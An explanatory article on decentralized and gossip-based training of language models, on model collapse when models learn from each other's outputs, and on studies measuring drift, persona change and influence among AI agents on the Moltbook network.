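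Newer methods combine the two ideas. Chen and colleagues list Push-DIGing, which adds tracking to push-sum, and Push-Pull, which mixes parameters with row-stochastic weights and gradient estimates with column-stochastic ones. Both reach the exact optimum with a constant step size, but the guarantees assume a smooth, bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, and neural network losses don't have that shape.

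### Language models trained without a central average

Large training runs usually average gradients across all machines at every step, which requires fast connections. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) presents GASLoC, a method that replaces this averaging with random exchanges between each machine and one or two partners. The exchanges are symmetric, so they favour no machine.

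A model with 551 million parameters was trained on 11 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, with 30 learning steps between exchanges. When eight machines each had two partners, the final loss on unseen text was 2.64, the same as for DiLoCo, which averages across all machines every 30 steps. With sixteen machines, the loss was 2.72, against 2.67 for DiLoCo.

Larger groups benefit when machines send less per message but exchange with more partners. In *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026), each machine sends only the parameters that have changed most, about 3 per cent of the total, to half of the other machines. The table gives the final loss of a 134-million-parameter model when the machines exchanged parameters after every step.

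| Method | 8 machines | 32 machines | 128 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradients across all machines | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| GASLoC, two partners, all parameters | 3.19 | 3.24 | 3.37 |
| SPICE, half of the machines, 3% of parameters | 3.19 | 3.20 | 3.23 |

In another experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on eight machines, SPICE reached a loss of 2.368, compared with 2.362 for full gradient averaging. Each machine sent a quarter of a model's worth of parameters per round with SPICE, compared with 1.75 models' worth with full gradient averaging.

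SPICE's averaging step doesn't exactly preserve the mean. If machine A sends a parameter to machine B but B doesn't send the same one back, only B's copy changes, as in one-sided gossip. The losses suggest this does little damage, but they provide almost no evidence about unequal influence, because all the machines drew from the same body of text. Their objectives were therefore nearly identical, and any weighting of them would have led to much the same model. Testing the weighted objective would require machines with different data, such as one language each.

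### Averaging parameters does not average answers

Averaging models' parameters can change the mean of their answers even when it leaves the mean of the parameters exactly the same. This can happen, for example, with small models that have two parameters, a and b, and whose stated value is a × b.

| | a | b | Stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Model 2 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Average of the parameters | 9 | 6 | 54 |

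The mean answer is 50, but if both models adopt the average parameters, they will both answer 54. The mean answer can shift even more when the models already agree. If model 2 instead has a = −8 and b = −10, both models answer 80, but their average parameters are zero, so after averaging they would both answer 0. In larger networks, too, quite different parameters can produce the same answers.

For this model, the mean answer minus the answer at the mean parameters is (a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)/4. Halving both differences cuts this gap to a quarter, so averaging does little harm while the copies are close. Machines in decentralized training start from identical copies and average often, which keeps the copies close. Averaging separately trained models is much riskier.

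### Models that learn from each other's answers

Distillation avoids this problem because it works on outputs. A student model learns to reproduce a teacher's answers, and in mutual distillation each model is both student and teacher. If every model perfectly learned the average of its neighbours' answers, the stated values would follow the DeGroot update.

In practice, models learn from a finite number of examples. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, analyse this for linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to data that other models generated in the previous round. The new estimates are approximately a row-stochastic average of the old ones plus sampling error, with each source weighted by its share of the training data. A model that supplies more of the others' data therefore has more influence.

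In one of their examples, three models learn only from each other. If each takes half of its data from each of the other two, the weights are doubly stochastic, so the expected average stays constant. But the sampling errors accumulate as in the earlier random walk. With independent errors of 5 points per model per round, the average has a standard deviation of about 26 points after 80 rounds.

Wu and colleagues say that a model collapses if the ratio of its error to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data grows without limit. They prove that this happens to every model that learns, directly or through others, from a model with no link back to a stable source. Real data is a stable source, and so is a model that has stopped changing. Adding a single link can cause collapse. In another example, a fixed model is the stable source for four others, and all five collapse once it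 starts learning from one of them.

By this definition, even a model with 90 per cent real data collapses if the rest comes from one of the three drifting models. The effect is small over a realistic number of rounds, because the model inherits only about a tenth of the drift, or 2.6 points after 80 rounds. The inherited error would take roughly 300 rounds to match the model's own sampling error of 5 points.

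### Following a population over generations

*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) derives the mean and variance of a population of models in each generation. The models publish their outputs in a shared pool, and each then trains on a mixture of that pool and the real data it started with. If the models train only on the pool, the variance grows in proportion to the number of generations. If they keep using enough informative real data, the variance levels off and the expected estimates approach the truth. The reused real data acts much like the attachment to a starting value in the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

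Vu and colleagues also trained three small language models, copies of OPT-350m, for 15 generations. One specialised in school mathematics and the other two in science questions. When half of the training data came from the pool, the models' losses on each task became similar, partly because each model improved on tasks that its own data didn't cover. The experiment measured losses on questions with right answers, so it shows that the models converged but not whether an average opinion would have drifted.

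### Sampling, filtering and outside data

An average can also hide the loss of rare answers. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) shows that when a simple model of word frequencies learns repeatedly from finite samples of its own text, it follows the Wright–Fisher process from population genetics, in which each generation is a random sample of the one before. A word's expected frequency stays constant, so its frequency is a martingale. (Geneticists call the random changes "drift", although they have no preferred direction.)

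A word that doesn't appear in one generation's sample disappears permanently, unless the model gives some probability to words it hasn't seen. In a sample of 1,000 words, a word with a frequency of one in a thousand has a 37 per cent chance of disappearing in one generation. Common views are less likely to disappear, but their shares still drift. If half of 1,000 texts support a proposal, the standard deviation of that share after 100 generations is about 15 percentage points.

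Real models don't copy their training data this neutrally. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) models a learner as Wright–Fisher sampling plus a measurable bias in one direction. Like the biased errors discussed earlier, this bias doesn't average out in a larger sample.

Filtering can also add bias. Suppose a quality filter keeps every text that supports the proposal but only 90 per cent of those that oppose it, perhaps because it scores the tone of supporting texts slightly higher. The ratio of supporting to opposing texts then grows by a factor of 1/0.9 in each generation. Support rises from 50 per cent to 74 per cent after ten generations and 89 per cent after twenty, however many texts there are. A filter that keeps correct answers causes drift in the same way, but that drift is intended.

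Fresh outside data limits both kinds of movement. When the three models learn only from each other, the standard deviation of their average reaches 26 points after 80 rounds and keeps growing. If each model also takes 10 per cent of its data from a reliable outside source, the standard deviation levels off at about 6.6 points. Outside data can also bring back words the models have lost.

Outside data doesn't fully correct a biased filter. If 10 per cent of each generation's texts come from outside, bypass the filter and are evenly split on the proposal, support settles at about 70 per cent instead of climbing toward 100. Outside data also pulls the population toward its own average. If only 20 per cent of the outside texts support the proposal, a population that starts at 50 per cent and uses no filter will move toward 20.

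## Observations of Moltbook, a public network of AI agents

Moltbook is a public website, similar to Reddit, where many people have set up their own AI agents. The agents post in topical forums called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down, while humans watch. Researchers assembled all the groups described so far, but on Moltbook nobody assigns the agents a question or a starting opinion.

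Moltbook opened in late January 2026. On 10 March, Meta said it had agreed to buy the site (Bloomberg, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026). Its founders were to join Meta's AI laboratory (Sobhan, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*, 2026). The site was still running in early August, when a researcher was collecting posts from it. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), revised that October, counts more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

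Sources disagree about what the agents remember. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, say the agents have memory. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, describe agents that rely on their owner's standing instructions and the current thread, and have no explicit memory of their past. Both may be right about some agents, since owners configure them differently. An instruction repeated in every prompt can limit how far an agent's opinion moves, much as a starting value does in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. An agent without memory may also lose an opinion it picked up in one thread before it reaches the next.

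### A steady centre

Li, Li and Zhou analysed 290,251 posts from the site's opening to 8 February. They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, so that similar texts get similar lists. The mean of the embeddings of one day's N posts is that day's centroid:

cₜ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N.

After the first few days, the centroids of any two days had a cosine similarity close to 1. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average similarity between individual posts stayed low, so the posts remained diverse while their average stayed steady.

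A steady centre doesn't require agents to influence each other, because averaging many posts removes most of their differences. Suppose all embeddings have length one, every post is an independent draw from an unchanging pool, and two posts have an average similarity of s. Two centroids of N posts each then have a similarity of about

s / (s + (1 − s)/N).

In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Kopteva (2026) applied the same embedding model to Moltbook posts from April and May. The overall mean embedding had a length of 0.319, which implies an s of about 0.10. With 250 posts per centroid, the formula gives 0.97, and Kopteva measured 0.96 for centroids of up to 250 posts taken about six hours apart. With 10,000 posts, the formula gives 0.999, so Li, Li and Zhou's result is close to what unrelated posts would produce.

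Sample size may also partly explain the rapid stabilisation in the first days. With the same s, a day with only 20 posts would have a similarity of about 0.83 to a later day with thousands, even if the pool of posts never changed. Li, Li and Zhou's record of interactions includes 19 agents on 28 January and 6,753 three days later.

The high similarity can also hide real changes. When Kopteva subtracted the overall mean from every centroid, the similarity between consecutive samples fell from 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39. Sampling noise explains some of this drop. But samples three to four days apart still had a similarity of about 0.19, and removing each month's mean or a steady trend cut that similarity by half or more. The average content therefore seems to have shifted slowly over the two months, although the original centroids looked almost constant.

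### Do agents move toward the centre, or toward each other?

Li, Li and Zhou also followed individual agents with at least ten posts. They split each agent's posts into an earlier and a later half, computed a centroid for each half, and used three measures:

- **Individual drift** is 1 − cos(early, late), where cos is the cosine similarity of the two centroids. It measures how far the agent's own content moved.
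- **Shared direction** is the cosine similarity between the agent's change, late − early, and the mean change of all agents.
- **Movement toward the centre** is cos(late, centre) − cos(early, centre), where the centre is the mean embedding of all posts.

Individual agents drifted modestly, in no common direction, and moved toward the centre about as often as away from it. The most active agents drifted least, which Li, Li and Zhou interpret as inertia, though they note that small samples make less active agents look more variable. This sampling effect can be large. For an agent that never changes and whose posts have an average similarity of 0.4, the formula above gives an apparent drift of 0.23 with ten posts and 0.03 with a hundred.

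A test for influence compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote after. On average, the later posts were no more similar than the earlier ones to the post the agent had commented on. The result was about the same for randomly chosen posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

This is good evidence against a large, lasting change in what agents write about after one exchange. It is weaker evidence about opinions, because an agent might change its mind about a proposal without writing about it again. A brief effect would also be hard to see in an average over 20 posts, and the test mainly covers agents that post a lot.

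### Personas and social reward

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found more movement in a larger dataset of 148,335 agents and just over a million posts from the site's first month. Many agents have a public description, or persona, that states their interests. For 9,214 agents with a sufficiently long persona and at least three posts, the study compared the persona with the posts written before and after the agent's most upvoted post. The average similarity fell from 0.345 before that post to 0.256 after it, and 71 per cent of the agents moved away from their persona.

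The paper attributes agents' movement away from their personas to social reward. Agents whose top post scored higher were more likely to move away, which fits that explanation. But similarity to the persona falls over time anyway, so posts written after the reward would tend to be less similar even if the reward had no effect. Among agents active for at least a week, the running average of similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh, regardless of the votes they received. Comparing rewarded agents with similar agents that received no reward at that point would help separate the two effects.

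A burst of automated posts may have added to the fall. Agents created, or "minted", tokens in a trading system called mbc-20 by posting short blocks of code, and these posts make up 57 per cent of the dataset. An agent that won votes in early February and then began minting would appear to abandon its persona.

The agents' personas were a poor guide to what they wrote. Feng and colleagues paired personas with posts and comments from randomly chosen agents, and set a similarity threshold that 5 per cent of these pairs exceeded. Only 5.8 per cent of posts exceeded it when paired with their own author's persona.

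Li, Li and Zhou tested the effect of votes differently. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent and found that its next ten were no closer to the high-scoring posts than to the low-scoring ones. Randomly reassigning the scores gave almost the same results. The two findings are compatible, because an agent can depart from its persona without moving toward whatever won votes. But only Li, Li and Zhou controlled for changes over time, and they found no sign that votes steer content.

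### How agents can move while the average stays still

Agents can move away from their personas without moving in a common direction. If an agent described as a gardener starts writing about poetry and one described as a poet starts writing about gardening, both have left their personas, but their average content stays the same. Even without exact swaps, moves in unrelated directions largely cancel. If 10,000 agents each move the same distance in independent directions, their mean moves only about a hundredth of that distance.

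Newcomers can also hide a shift that the remaining agents share. Suppose a population averages 50 on some question. Half of the agents leave, and the average of the other half rises from 50 to 60. If the newcomers who replace the departed agents average 40, the population's average is still 50.

Conversely, the average can change without any agent changing its value if agents leave selectively. If 50 agents are at 80 and 50 are at 20, the average is 50. If half of those at 20 leave, the average rises to 60.

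Li, Han and colleagues found signs of such sorting over the site's first 100 days. Of the 42 forums they studied, 12 had posts that became significantly more alike and eight had posts that became significantly less so. In the forums that converged, agents active in at least ten of the 18 weeks did not become more alike. Instead, newcomers' first posts already resembled the forum they joined, with an average similarity of 0.47 to its centroid, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen other forum. Agents whose posts were closer to the forum's centroid also stayed slightly longer, an average of 3.7 weeks compared with 3.4.

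Part of the newcomers' resemblance must come from posting on topic, since a first post in a forum about a digital currency will usually be about that currency. Li, Han and colleagues show that agents' public descriptions explain only 5.6 per cent of the variation in resemblance, but this doesn't rule out the topic of the post itself. Whatever the explanation, the agents' stays are short, so most of those that determined the centroid in May probably played no part in determining it in February.

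Over a longer period, individual agents did change. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, followed 30,076 regularly active agents until mid-June. They measured the diversity of each agent's weekly output as the average distance among its posts and comments. Agents in their eight-week sample averaged 0.49, compared with about 0.89 for two unrelated Reddit posts. Diversity fell by 0.013 per week during agents' first four weeks. Agents' distance from their closest peers also fell slightly, but this decline was much smaller, and a comparison of older and younger agents in the same week did not confirm it. Reddit users showed neither decline.

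These results qualify Li, Li and Zhou's account of lasting diversity, which was based on less than two weeks of data. They don't show that the agents are approaching a shared opinion, because an agent's output also narrows when it writes about fewer subjects each week, whatever its views on them.

### How far people direct the accounts

Some of the movement comes from owners changing their agents' setups. Lai and colleagues describe an owner who first focused an agent on food affordability, then broadened its scope to finance after noticing that its responses had become repetitive. In the public record, such an agent appears to drift by itself. Of 53 owners who answered a survey, 50 had changed their agent's setup, and about two thirds made changes at least weekly. These figures probably overstate how involved owners generally are, because the survey covered only agents with distinctive output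 and fewer than a fifth of the owners contacted gave usable answers.

People may also have started some of the activity that drew attention to the site. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to separate human-influenced from autonomous activity and, according to Feng and colleagues' summary, found that humans started many of the viral episodes. It also cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site.

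*Form Without Function* (2026) reports that when Moltbook's operators changed the platform's hard rules, agents' behaviour changed overnight, including how much they posted and upvoted, while softer guidance had little effect. Other traits, such as uniform vocabulary and a flattering tone, persisted through these changes, and the paper attributes them to the underlying models. A shared instruction or model can therefore shift the average, or hold it steady, even if agents don't influence each other.

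### Why a stable centroid is not average consensus

A steady average doesn't imply that agents agree, let alone that they agree on the starting average. Moltbook's centroid is also an average of post embeddings, not of stated values. Lai and colleagues point out that embeddings depend on topic, genre, length and phrasing. Posts that argue opposite sides of a question in similar words can therefore be close together, and posts that reach the same conclusion for different reasons can be far apart.

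The centroid is also an average over posts, not over agents like the collective average. If agent A is at 80, agent B is at 20 and each posts once, both averages are 50. If A posts three times and B still posts once, the average over posts rises to 65, although neither agent has changed its opinion.

A change of topic can move the centroid much further. Feng and colleagues counted 356,389 minting posts on 9 February, 96 per cent of that day's posts. The centroid of all posts that day must have been close to the embedding of a minting post. Li, Li and Zhou's data end on 8 February and exclude posts repeated more than 1,000 times.

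Nobody knows how much weight each agent gives to the others' stated values, because the public record shows who commented on whose post but not what an agent read without replying or how much it was affected. The comments suggest that attention is uneven. In Feng and colleagues' data, only 2.9 per cent of commenting relationships were mutual. *Modeling Emotional Dynamics in Agent-to-Agent Interactions on Moltbook* (2026) cites a network analysis in which a few central accounts dominated in a broadcast-like pattern.

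Li, Li and Zhou's counts also suggest that some influence on Moltbook is one-way. They found 38,830 agents that wrote posts but only 18,285 that wrote comments, so at least 20,000 posted without ever commenting. Other agents commented on many of their posts. If comments were a reliable sign of listening, these agents would influence others while listening to nobody, which doubly stochastic weights rule out. But agents can listen without commenting, so the counts are not conclusive.

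A steady collective average could therefore mean that the agents ignore each other, that they average with balanced weights, or that a shared prior has already pulled them to its target. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) addresses a similar question about vocabulary. It found about twice as much semantic drift on Moltbook as on two human platforms, and examines whether the changes differ from what independent sampling in each period would produce. Its candidate explanation is that the models' parameters don't accumulate a memory of past interactions.

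### Influence between agents and answers to a fixed question

Some studies look for influence within a thread instead of across an agent's later posts. Feng and colleagues found conflict in 13.7 per cent of comments on posts that were hostile toward another agent, compared with 3.6 per cent of comments on other posts. When an early comment was hostile, the share among later comments rose from 11.1 to 25.9 per cent. The first hostile message may have influenced the later ones, but a divisive topic could also have provoked them all. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) studies the spread of sentiment on Moltbook, and cautions that its sentiment labels come from a classifier.

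Agents that comment on each other may also have been similar beforehand. Li, Han and colleagues cite a proof by Shalizi and Thomas that observational network data generally can't distinguish influence from this kind of selection. The controlled experiments avoid the problem by changing what an agent reads.

None of these Moltbook studies follows the same agents' positions on one question over time. Controlled studies do this routinely. *Physics of Agents* (2026), for example, compares each group's net opinion at the start and after eight steps. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), every agent sees which of two opinions each other agent supports.

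Asking questions on Moltbook is unlikely to produce enough data. Li, Li and Zhou published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received valid recommendations.

Researchers could test for drift better by recruiting agents' owners and privately asking the same agents the same question every week, requiring a numerical answer. They could then calculate the collective average directly and separate changes among continuing agents from the effects of agents joining and leaving. To find out whether reading other agents' posts caused a change, they would also need to randomize which posts each agent saw and record every change its owner made to its instructions.
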